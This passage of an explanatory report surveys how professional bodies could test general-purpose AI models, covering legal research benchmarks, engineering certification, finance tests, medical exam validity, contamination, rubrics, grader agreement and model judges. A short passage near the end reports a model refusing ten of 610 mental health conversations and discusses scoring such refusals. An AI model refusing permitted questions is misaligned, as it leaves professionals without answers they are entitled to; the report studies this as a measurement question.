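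ChatGPT scored 74% overall, the legal products between 76% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT's 80% matched the legal products' average, while the lawyers got 71%, according to Legal Tech Monitor. ChatGPT did worse on sources, scoring 70% against the products' average of 76%. Sources made up 40% of the overall score, so that six-point gap lowered ChatGPT's total by 2.4 points, which is most of its deficit. On this evidence, a lawyer who pays for a specialist product gets better sources but not more accurate answers. Better sources are still worth paying for, because a lawyer has to check the citations before filing anything in court.

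The AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. On the questions where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of nine points. The lawyers' strengths included questions that required judgement or an understanding of context. Most participants did much worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's average hardly changed. There were only 14 such questions, so that result may not hold in a larger test.

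The test did not allow follow-up questions, as ordinary research does, and its instructions named the jurisdiction to search, which researchers often have to decide for themselves. It also did not cover the three largest legal research platforms, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and vLex withdrew.

A separate comparison of contract drafting had a similar result. *Beyond the Hype*, Ballard's article for business lawyers in the Oregon State Bar, reports that the research group Legalbenchmarks.ai tested seven legal products and six general-purpose ones in 2025 and found no meaningful difference in how reliable or useful their drafts were. The legal products stood out for features such as clause libraries and links to Microsoft Word. The article covers seven independent studies, none of which the Oregon bar ran.

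### Newer models and harder questions

The Australian law firm Allens (2025) tests general-purpose products on Australian law, which most American benchmarks don't cover. The firm uses 30 difficult questions from ten practice areas and asks each one three times to see how much the answers vary. In April 2025, 23 of its senior legal experts marked the answers for substance, citations and clarity, using a lawyer five years into practice as the standard.

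GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1 all beat the best score from Allens' 2024 test. The firm gave o1 and GPT-4o the highest averages, but found the quality of answers inconsistent. GPT-4o generally did worse without web search, but on some questions the search results seemed to weaken its answer.

Allens concluded that more data and training were unlikely to fix the models' weaknesses in legal analysis, arguing that the models predict likely sequences of words and don't reason about the law. Later results are strong evidence against that forecast.

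Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* has 413 questions written by practising lawyers, each with a reference answer and a rubric. Each model can search case law and the web for up to three hours before it answers. One question concerns a haulage company in Virginia that leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The cooling systems fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt, so the haulage company stops paying. The answer depends on Virginia's rules for finance leases, and a model that applied ordinary sales law could give fluent but harmful advice.

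Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview version from February 2026, fully answered 20.67% of the questions. In the results of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 55.29%. Vals AI calculates these scores from 208 of the questions, so the leader fully answered 116 and the runners-up 115 each. A society that recommended Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Opus 5 because of this ranking would be relying on a difference of one question.

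The score of about 56% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 80% accuracy in the October 2025 study because the marking is far stricter. An answer counts only if it meets every item in its rubric, and the average rubric has about nine items. If a model met each item 94% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all nine right only about 57% of the time. Vals AI chose this rule because a nearly complete legal answer can look sound while omitting something essential.

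Allens was right to worry about some kinds of legal reasoning. On average, the models gave fully correct answers to 28.4% of all questions, but to only 20.7% of those that required them to reconcile several legal authorities. The average was 48.8% in health law but only 15.9% in family law, where even Gemini 4 Carbon answered just ten of 22 questions fully. A bar's family law section would need to publish the family law figure, because the overall score would make its members too confident in the models.

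Older benchmarks can fail to show such differences. On *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 mostly short legal reasoning tasks created in 2023, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.40% and Claude Opus 5 scored 86.97% in Vals AI's October 2026 results. On Legal Research Bench, however, Claude Opus 5 fully answered more than twice as many questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI has already retired another test, *CaseLaw*, which covered Canadian court cases, because scores had levelled off.

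Progress is also easy to misread when the tests change. Ballard suggested that OpenAI's models had improved from 57% accuracy in May 2024 to 86% in December 2025. The first figure comes from a Stanford study of how often legal research tools hallucinate, and the second from LegalBench. On LegalBench, GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.46% and GPT-5 scored 86.02%, a gain of less than six points. Even a bar association that runs no tests needs someone who can spot such mismatches before it passes results on to members.

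Legal Research Bench tests models connected to Vals AI's own search tools, a combination no law firm can buy, so its scores don't measure ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as lawyers use them. The October 2025 study tested the ChatGPT product itself, but its results are now more than a year old. A bar that wanted current figures for the products its members use would have to commission a new test or run one itself.

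### Certificates from an engineering body

IEEE, a professional body for engineers and computing specialists, has gone further than the bar associations towards certification. Its CertifAIEd scheme offers one certificate for people who have studied AI ethics and another for AI products. To get the product certificate, a company first compares its product with IEEE's criteria. Authorised assessors then examine the product independently, and if it passes, the company can display IEEE's mark.

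The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. They address how a company designs and runs its product, so a certificate might assure a buyer that people remain responsible for the system and that it protects personal data. The certificate wouldn't show an engineer whether the product's calculations are right.

A product could meet all four of IEEE's criteria and still get an engineering calculation wrong. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot for the greatest bending moment in a six-metre beam that rests on a support at each end and carries ten kilonewtons per metre. The formula is the load per metre times the square of the length, divided by eight, which gives 45 kilonewton-metres. If the chatbot divides by 12, which is correct for the moment at the ends of a beam with rigidly fixed ends, it gets 30, and the engineer could choose a beam that is too weak.

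IEEE has also produced a joint specification with the German electrical engineering association VDE and two French partners, Positive AI and IRT SystemX. The IEEE Standards Association describes it as the foundation for an "AI Trust label" that would grade systems on six principles instead of passing or failing them. One principle is technical robustness and safety, a phrase that also appears in the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. There it includes accuracy, so the specification comes closer to assessing technical correctness than CertifAIEd does. But it is a general framework for all kinds of AI systems, so an assessor who wanted to know whether a chatbot can size a beam would still need a set of engineering problems with worked answers.

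By the time of that announcement, 167 people in 28 countries had qualified as CertifAIEd assessors. IEEE's page for the scheme quotes an official from the City of Vienna, which had one of its programs certified, but names no certified general-purpose model. IEEE also has a registry where buyers can look for a particular product.

The institutions for civil, structural, mechanical and chemical engineers would be well placed to write the missing problems, because many of them already publish design codes or set examinations. If any of them has ranked general-purpose models on design work, the results are not widely known.

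### Finance

Outside testers have also supplied the prominent benchmarks in finance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers four, all from Vals AI: TaxEval, MortgageTax, CorpFin and Finance Agent. TaxEval consists of tax questions, while MortgageTax requires models to read details from images of tax documents. CorpFin tests whether models understand long credit agreements, and Finance Agent gives them research tasks that a junior analyst might do with company filings.

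These tasks overlap with the work of accountants and investment analysts but leave out much of it. TaxEval could show an accountant whether a model gets the tax rules right, but not whether it can audit a company's accounts or detect that a manager's explanation doesn't fit the records. Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, would learn even less from the four benchmarks.

Accounting institutes, actuarial societies and the CFA Institute, which sets exams for investment professionals, have the expertise to fill these gaps. They may have tried models on their own exam questions or members' work, but the AI Index's finance section doesn't use a test from any of them.

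### What radiology has that these fields lack

RSNA can run its competitions because radiology departments share their scans. Law firms hold plenty of contracts, memos and case files, but they owe their clients confidentiality. Deleting the names often isn't enough, since the facts of a large takeover or a well-known dispute can identify the people involved. The firms in the Vals AI studies therefore did something unusual by supplying questions and answers based on everyday practice. Most of the questions in Legal Research Bench are private, although Vals AI will license 200 of them. A bar association that wanted its own test would have to pay for access or ask its members to write new questions.

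Radiology also has a longer tradition of testing products before sale, because makers of imaging software are used to producing evidence for the Food and Drug Administration. In the United States, lawyers can buy legal research products without any agency's approval. Engineers have long checked calculation software against problems with known answers, but this is much harder to do with a chatbot that accepts any question.

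Legal answers can also be hard to verify. Later evidence may settle a disagreement about an X-ray, but a court may never rule on the point on which the three research products gave different answers in California. A correct answer can also become wrong when the law changes. Engineers can confirm by calculation that the bending moment in the example is 45 kilonewton-metres, and an insurer eventually learns how close an actuary's estimate of future claims was. Engineering and actuarial societies could therefore build tests with more certain answers than radiologists or lawyers usually have, if members were willing to share old designs and claims records.

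## Writing test material that reflects professional work

A professional society that decides to test general-purpose models will probably think of its own examination first, because the questions already exist, experts have checked them, and a computer can mark the answers. Many AI researchers have also used professional exams. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most popular was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams.

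### Why an exam is a weak test of a model

A medical exam samples a small part of what a doctor needs, and the examiners infer the rest from the candidate's training. Someone who answers a written question about chest pain has also spent years on hospital wards, where supervisors would have noticed a trainee who couldn't question a patient or follow untidy notes. The written paper therefore only has to check knowledge. Even so, Britain's licensing assessment combines a multiple-choice test with a practical assessment of clinical and professional skills, as Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

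A model that answers the chest pain question has had no such supervision. It may have learned the answer from text that includes hundreds of similar questions, and still be unable to find the one relevant line in a long patient record. Alaa and colleagues point out that examiners refined their exams over decades by observing people, and that researchers have compared exam scores with doctors' later careers, but they see no compelling reason to assume that the scores mean the same thing for a model.

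The researchers also tested whether a correct exam answer showed usable knowledge. For each MedQA question, they found ten patient records in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. If correct answers showed usable knowledge, a model that got a question right should nearly always have handled the matching patients. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. It scored 29% on the cases that matched questions it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer barely predicted how it would do with a similar patient. The link was somewhat stronger for Llama 3, a Meta model, which scored 48% on all the real cases and 56% on those that matched questions it had answered correctly.

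Both models are now obsolete. GPT-4's result is also harder to interpret because the model often gave no answer when shown real notes. The method is still useful because a society with hospital partners could repeat it with current models.

### Why the pass mark doesn't carry over

Many exam boards set their pass marks by the Angoff method. Each judge on a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark. Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions.

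| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment for a severe allergic reaction | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Safe dose of a common painkiller for a child | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Meaning of a routine blood result | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Choice of a second drug for high blood pressure | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Name of a rare inherited disorder | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
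| Pass mark | | | | 3.10 out of 5 |

The pass mark is 62%, so on a 100-question paper of the same difficulty a candidate would need 62 correct answers.

A person who gets four of these five questions right has most likely missed the rare disorder. A model might name the disorder easily, because textbooks describe it, but get the allergic reaction wrong. Both would pass with the same score, although only the model's mistake could kill someone within minutes. The judges can't solve this by imagining a barely competent model, because they don't know from experience which questions such a model would get wrong. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, but that language models in the same study sometimes chose options a doctor must never choose.

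### What more realistic tests have found

The best-known comparison of exams with real clinical text comes from BRIDGE, a benchmark from researchers at Mass General Brigham and other institutions. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. Those scores belong to different models. According to *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on American licensing questions in another study and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE.

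BRIDGE has 87 tasks from 59 collections of hospital notes, case reports and online consultations, in nine languages. Its overall score averages different kinds of measurement, so a model's score of 44.8 doesn't mean that it did 44.8% of the work correctly. The best score for judging whether one statement follows from another was 87.6, while the best for assigning standard medical codes was 9.9. When the researchers added five worked examples to the instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest of any model. Part of the original shortfall, but not all of it, therefore came from instructions that didn't make clear what kind of answer was expected.

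No doctors did the BRIDGE tasks for comparison, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. All the models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier. BRIDGE is good evidence that an exam score is a poor guide to how well a model works with clinical records, but for these reasons it is much weaker evidence of how far today's models fall short of doctors.

Other tests show a similar drop. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. Leading models scored 84–90% on tests of knowledge and 45–69% on tests designed to resemble practice. The review also cites a more direct comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case summaries to 62.7% in conversations with a patient. Doctors have to know what to ask to get the relevant facts that an exam question already includes.

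A test that resembles practice is not necessarily valid. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), 45% of 56 medical benchmarks never addressed whether their scores were related to clinical performance.

### General-purpose models against clinical products

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is one of the most widely used alternatives to exam questions. The model writes one reply to each conversation, and a marker checks it against a rubric developed by a group of 262 physicians from 26 specialties. If the reply asks the patient a question, the model never sees an answer. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) criticises the rubrics for rewarding exhaustive, cautious replies. Such replies may suit an advice line for patients, but a doctor between appointments often wants something shorter.

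*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares three general-purpose models with two products made for clinicians on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench items.

| Model or product | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
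| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

On the exam questions, the general-purpose models averaged about five points more than the clinical products, a difference that was not statistically significant. On HealthBench, the difference was about 17 points and was significant. A society that used only exam questions could have concluded that the choice of product didn't matter much. It would also have passed all five, since even the lowest MedQA score is far above the 62% in the Angoff example.

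GPT-5's lead on HealthBench deserves some caution because OpenAI made GPT-5, the benchmark and the model that marked the answers. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to favour Gemini and Claude, which also beat both clinical products. OpenEvidence had advertised a score of 100% on licensing questions, about ten points more than it scored here.

Vishwanath and colleagues had to enter every question into the clinical products by hand, which kept their samples small. They also warn that developers may have trained some of the models or products on the benchmarks. A society could reduce that risk by collecting unpublished queries from its members and asking clinicians to judge the answers. Developers have since replaced all three general-purpose models, but newer models from the same companies also beat clinical tools in the study that Darwin Research described.

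### From a list of tasks to a set of cases

A society that wants better material than exam questions can start by listing what its members do. For MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks, a Stanford-led team drafted a list of 98 tasks and showed it to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The team then expanded the list to 121 tasks in five categories: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, research, and administration.

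The list included administrative work that exams don't test, such as scheduling and billing. All nine models in the MedHELM paper did worst on this work, scoring between 0.53 and 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 on clinical notes. Rankings on general benchmarks also predicted medical performance poorly. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked above 86% of models on general benchmarks but above only 44% on medical tasks.

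Newer models have since joined the MedHELM leaderboard. GPT-5 led on 5 February 2026 with a win rate of 0.703, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026). A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that it wins. This helps a hospital choose between models, but the top-ranked model could still be unsafe.

After listing the tasks, the society has to decide how many cases each one gets. That number should reflect both how often members use AI for the task and how much harm a mistake could do. Member surveys like those of the AMA and the State Bar of Texas already provide some figures on frequency, and a regulator's complaint files or an insurer's claims can help to estimate harm. Suppose family doctors ask AI to draft letters four times as often as they ask it to check for drug interactions. Sampling by frequency alone would give 80 of 100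 cases to letters and 20 to interactions. If a panel judges that a typical mistake about interactions does four times as much harm as one in a letter, each task should get 50 cases.

Rare emergencies need a minimum number of cases, even when the calculation gives fewer, or the test might not include any. Publishing a separate score for each task also helps, because writing good letters doesn't make up for missing a drug interaction. MedHELM has 37 benchmarks, but 15 of its 22 subcategories contain only one, so its results for each of those kinds of work depend heavily on a single set of questions.

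Members can then write cases or collect them from real work. Written cases are cheaper, raise fewer privacy problems and can cover situations that rarely occur, but their writers tend to leave out the clutter found in real records. Alaa and colleagues found that real clinical notes mentioned far more medical concepts than MedQA questions did, and that many of those concepts were irrelevant to the decision. A sensible compromise is to take a real record, change the identifying details and keep the abbreviations, repetition and contradictions.

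Each case also needs a reference answer. Two specialists can each write a draft independently and ask a third to settle any differences. If they record which guideline or law they relied on and its date, the society can find and correct every affected answer when that source changes. Sometimes competent experts will still disagree. For legal claims that could go either way, *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking for the best arguments on each side instead of a prediction of who will win. The same approach would work for an engineering case with two acceptable foundations.

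### Keeping part of the test secret

Contamination happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so any benchmark that people can download may end up in that data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

Suppose a model could correctly answer 70% of a society's 200 public questions without having seen them, but has memorised 40 of them. It gets those 40 right, plus about 112 of the other 160, and scores about 76%. On 200 secret questions of the same difficulty, it would score about 70%. The society can report the lower figure and treat the difference as a sign that the model has memorised some of the public questions.

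Keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its errors, build on it or see exactly where a model went wrong. Guha and colleagues describe a choice between transparency and informativeness, and think public benchmarks now stay useful for only a limited time. MedHELM uses both public and restricted benchmarks. Anyone can use 16 of them, seven require approval, and 14 are private. To get results on the private ones, researchers submit a model, which the MedHELM team tests in its own secure environment.

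A society could publish enough cases to show members and developers what the test is like, keep the rest secret, and replace some of those every year. It would also need an agreement with each AI company about storing the questions, because running the test usually sends them to the company's servers.

Rewriting old questions is another defence against memorisation. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) altered questions that Poland's medical examination centre had made public. If a model's score falls when the wording changes but the medicine stays the same, its original score probably depended partly on memory or the format of the question. Simulated conversations are harder to memorise because they have no standard answer. Medical examiners already use actors to test students and could use them to test chatbots too.

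### What societies own and what limits its use

Examination boards have large banks of unpublished questions, often with records of how many candidates answered each one correctly. Those records provide a human comparison, which BRIDGE lacks, at no extra cost. But boards reuse questions from year to year to keep their exams equally difficult, so if a question leaks during an AI test, the board may have to remove it from the human exam too. Retired questions are safer to use, although some will reflect outdated practice and former candidates may have posted others online from memory. Unpublished questions also share the weaknesses of exam questions described above.

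Case archives are more valuable than question banks. Societies and their members hold teaching collections, registry data, old designs and disciplinary decisions, but these are not a random sample of professional work. Guha and colleagues note that legal disputes with an obvious answer are less likely to produce a published judgment, so a test made from judgments contains too many close cases. Medical teaching collections probably have the same bias, since doctors tend to save unusual scans. A society can correct for this by checking its cases against the task list and adding ordinary ones.

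Copyright and confidentiality limit what a society can take from an archive. It usually controls the rights to its own questions and guidelines, but a teaching case may include a journal's photograph or another firm's drawings. Patient records need secure handling even after names are removed. Alaa and colleagues propose a way for hospitals to help without sharing records. Each hospital would compare models' scores on a public benchmark with their performance on its own patients, then report only how well the two matched. A medical society could organise this among its members' hospitals. A bar association, which can't easily use client files, may have to rely mostly on invented cases.

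Societies also have authority over guidelines, but usually only locally. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends that women start regular breast screening at 40, while the health service in England sends its first invitations from the age of 50. The answer "40" would therefore be correct in the US but not in England. The question has to state the country, or the test has to check for a clarifying question about it.

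Translation doesn't solve the problem either. In BRIDGE, every model did better on an English task than on its full Russian translation. A society in Poland or Norway can't assume that results from an American test apply to its members, even where the medicine is the same. International societies could share the cases that don't depend on local rules and leave national bodies to write the rest.

### Testing professional duties

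A model could answer every clinical question correctly and still reveal a patient's diagnosis to their employer. Accuracy scores don't measure several professional duties, including confidentiality, candour about mistakes and uncertainty, and knowing when to refer someone to another professional.

Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that most work on AI ethics assumes general values, such as fairness and avoiding harm, while professions have duties of their own that can conflict with those values. A lawyer's duty to keep a client's secrets, for example, can conflict with the general duty to warn someone who is in danger. A single scenario shows only which duty the model put first in that case. They propose a series of scenarios that differ slightly, to find where the model switches from one duty to the other.

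A test could include four versions of a case in which a lawyer asks an AI assistant whether to report what a client has said about a former business partner. The client is angry with the partner in the first version, says he would like to hurt him one day in the second, has bought a gun in the third, and is on his way to the partner's house in the fourth. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. An assistant that recommends disclosure in the first version is too quick to break confidence, and one that recommends silence in the fourth is dangerous. A panel of lawyers would have to decide about the second and third, and its answer would depend on the state, because some states require disclosure where the model rules only permit it.

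Asscher and Musolesi accept that whoever runs such a test has to choose the standard for judging the model. Societies are well placed to choose it because they already have codes of conduct and, in some cases, years of disciplinary decisions that interpret them. The approach is still a proposal, and the paper reports no results for any model. Good advice in a written scenario also wouldn't prove that an AI agent with access to a lawyer's email would act on it.

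Test writers can use ordinary records to test candour. They might remove a crucial blood result and see whether the model points out that it is missing or writes a confident summary anyway. They could also provide notes showing that a nurse gave the wrong dose, and ask the model to draft a letter to the patient. British doctors have a professional duty to tell patients when something has gone wrong with their care, so a fluent letter that left out the error would fail.

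HealthBench already covers emergency referrals as one of its seven themes, and Vishwanath and colleagues found that the general-purpose models scored significantly higher on that theme than the clinical products. MedHELM doesn't systematically test whether models express the right degree of uncertainty, and it leaves for future work the question of when a model should defer to a human expert.

A series of similar cases would test this duty well too. The patient might have a mild headache in the first version, a headache and fever in the second, and a headache, fever and stiff neck in the third, which could mean meningitis. The test also needs headaches that require only rest, because otherwise a model that sent everyone to hospital would pass.

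## Scoring answers and deciding how many cases are enough

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test, but realistic cases usually need a free-text answer. An answer about a child with a headache and a stiff neck might correctly name meningitis and still tell the parents to wait until morning. A society has to decide who marks such answers, by what standard, and how many it needs to see before it can call a product safe enough.

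### Three ways to mark a free-text answer

In expert rating, the simplest method, a specialist reads the answer and gives a verdict, as the radiologists did at the ACR's meeting. Specialists can spot faults nobody anticipated, but another specialist might disagree, and a verdict alone doesn't identify the fault.

A rubric leaves less room for opinion because it splits the verdict into smaller checks. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is its net points divided by the positive points available. Suppose a parent asks how much painkiller to give a child, and the rubric offers 20 positive points. One answer earns 10 because it gives the right dose but omits much of the other advice. Another earns 18 for thoroughness but loses 8 for recommending a dose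 that could poison the child, so both answers score 50%.

A society can avoid this by automatically failing any answer that doesn't meet certain criteria. PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work with patient records, is stricter, with the same all-or-nothing rule as Legal Research Bench. The 100 cases in PhysicianBench contain 670 checkpoints, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 roughly the first 40 words of difficult diagnostic cases that typically exceed 1,000 words. GPT-5 solved 42% of the cases if the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% if it had to come first.

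In the third method, a model applies the rubric. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that older automatic methods counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, so they could mark down a correct answer for using a synonym. Model judges handle synonyms but make other mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, warns that judges may favor the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent answers with weak reasoning, or answers from related models. Testers can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one and controlling for length.

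### How often experts agree

Two markers can agree often just because most answers are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the example below, two physicians each decide whether 400 answers meet a criterion.

| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A: met | 263 | 45 | 308 |
| Physician A: not met | 45 | 47 | 92 |
| Total | 308 | 92 | 400 |

They agree on 310 answers, or 77.5%. But each says "met" 77% of the time, so if they had assigned verdicts at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or 64.6%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

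The example roughly matches HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians judged that criteria were met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's developers had reported lower agreement, between 55% and 75%, probably because their measure gives more weight to the less common "not met" verdicts.

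Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of seven outlying graders reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked relevant facts, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem arose. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, but test writers can prevent some of it by supplying the missing facts, unless the test is meant to check whether the model asks for them.

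Agreement between graders in other studies depends heavily on the task. Buckley and colleagues found that physicians gave the same or nearly the same score to 95% of answers about managing patients but only 67% of answers on a detailed diagnostic rubric. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians marked 50 items with a kappa of 0.47. The kappa between one of them and the study's author was 0.88, so a society shouldn't rely on agreement figures that include scores from the people who designed the test.

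Agreement between expert raters was worst in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists train on a shared rubric and then rate 360 AI responses. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when ratings differ because of the responses and close to 0 when they differ because of the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong verdict could do the most harm.

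### Whose standard to apply

More training might not have helped, because the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies. In interviews with Jafari and colleagues, they described approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. If a reply gave a suicidal person a crisis number and ended the conversation, the three might rate it 5, 1 and 3 out of 5, respectively. The average would be 3, the same as for a reply that all three consider mediocre.

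Adding raters makes the average score more stable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a single counselling expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales, while the panel's average had an estimated reliability of 0.79 to 0.84. But if the raters hold incompatible philosophies, even a stable average may be a standard that no psychiatrist would defend.

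A society still has to choose a standard, and its members can challenge the people who choose it. A sensible policy would be to follow a guideline where one exists, accept any approach that a respectable part of the profession supports, and fail answers that every respectable part rejects. The society should publish that policy before it sees any results, or it could seem to have chosen the standard to suit a product.

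Possible harm needs a more cautious rule than a majority vote. If one of three markers thinks an answer is dangerous, a second panel can review it before the society overrules the warning. Patients should also have a say, since they bear the risk. The panel that developed the mental health benchmark *K-Bench* included people who had been patients (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026).

The standard also depends on whose work the product will support. Buckley and colleagues ask whether the product should be compared with an average physician or an expert, a generalist or a subspecialist. For a college of family doctors, the natural choice is a competent family doctor. A cardiologist would be a poor benchmark for advice that a family doctor needs in a ten-minute appointment, but should still check the reference answer.

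### Whether a model can do the marking

VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, provides some of the most detailed evidence on model judges. Its developer, the mental health company Spring Health, funded the validation study that Bentley (2026) describes in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The researchers wrote profiles of ten fictional users and had three models play each user with each of three chatbots, which produced 90 conversations. Three clinicians from a pool of six scored each conversation on five aspects of safety without knowing which chatbot it involved. Four model judges scored the same conversations.

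The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but works with any number of markers. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 between each judge and the clinicians' majority verdict.

These figures do not show that the judges were better than the clinicians. Suppose three clinicians each give the correct yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of answers, but their majority verdict is correct 97% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time would match the majority on about 88% of answers, so it would appear to beat the clinicians' 82% even though it is no more accurate than any of them. When Bentley treated one judge, GPT-4o, as another marker, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

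The most important figure for a society is how many dangerous replies the judges missed. The clinicians' majority gave 106 verdicts of "high potential for harm", and the judges caught between 82 and 90 of them. A society that let a judge work alone would have missed about one in five. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, most often over whether a reply had "high potential for harm" or was "best practice", partly because a single rubric item could move a reply from one to the other.

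Spring Health employed all six clinicians and trained them together, so markers from elsewhere might agree less. The result applies only to the version tested. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians rated chatbot behaviour "actively damaging" 7% of the time, while an earlier judge never used that rating. A later paper, *VERA-MH* (2026), reports agreement of at least 0.77 between experts and judges with a revised rubric. A society would have to check agreement again whenever it changed the judge or the rubric.

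*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a different problem, whether the choice of judge changes the results. Clinicians picked out 610 conversations about mental health from HealthBench, and GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each marked the answers from 20 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically. The reported correlations imply that any two judges disagreed about the order of only five to seven of the 190 possible pairs of models.

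Of the three judges, Gemini gave marks that averaged 0.077 above the overall mean on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Haiku's averaged 0.045 below it. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620 across all three. If those differences applied to its answers, it would get about 0.70 from Gemini and 0.58 from Claude Haiku, so whether it reached a pass mark of 0.60 would depend on the judge. Rankings depend less on the choice of judge than pass marks do, but the top five models were statistically tied, so the ranking wouldn't have identified a single best model.

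A society also has to decide how to score refusals. Claude Opus 5 declined to answer in ten of the 610 conversations, and Flathers and colleagues scored those refusals like any other answer. Excluding them raises its score to 0.631, just above the leader's 0.627. A society should count refusals if its members would need an answer to those questions. The main results compare the judges with one another, not with clinicians, so the judges could all be making the same mistakes.

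One overall figure for a judge's agreement with experts isn't enough, because agreement can vary between tasks. K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but on only 77.5% when grading the severity of suicide risk. Clinicians agreed with each other on just 65.7% of those severity ratings. Vowels and colleagues didn't correct these figures for chance, and the 94.2% includes some conversations they had used to tune the judge's instructions. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion, because it may recognise when an answer is complete but not whether it is safe.

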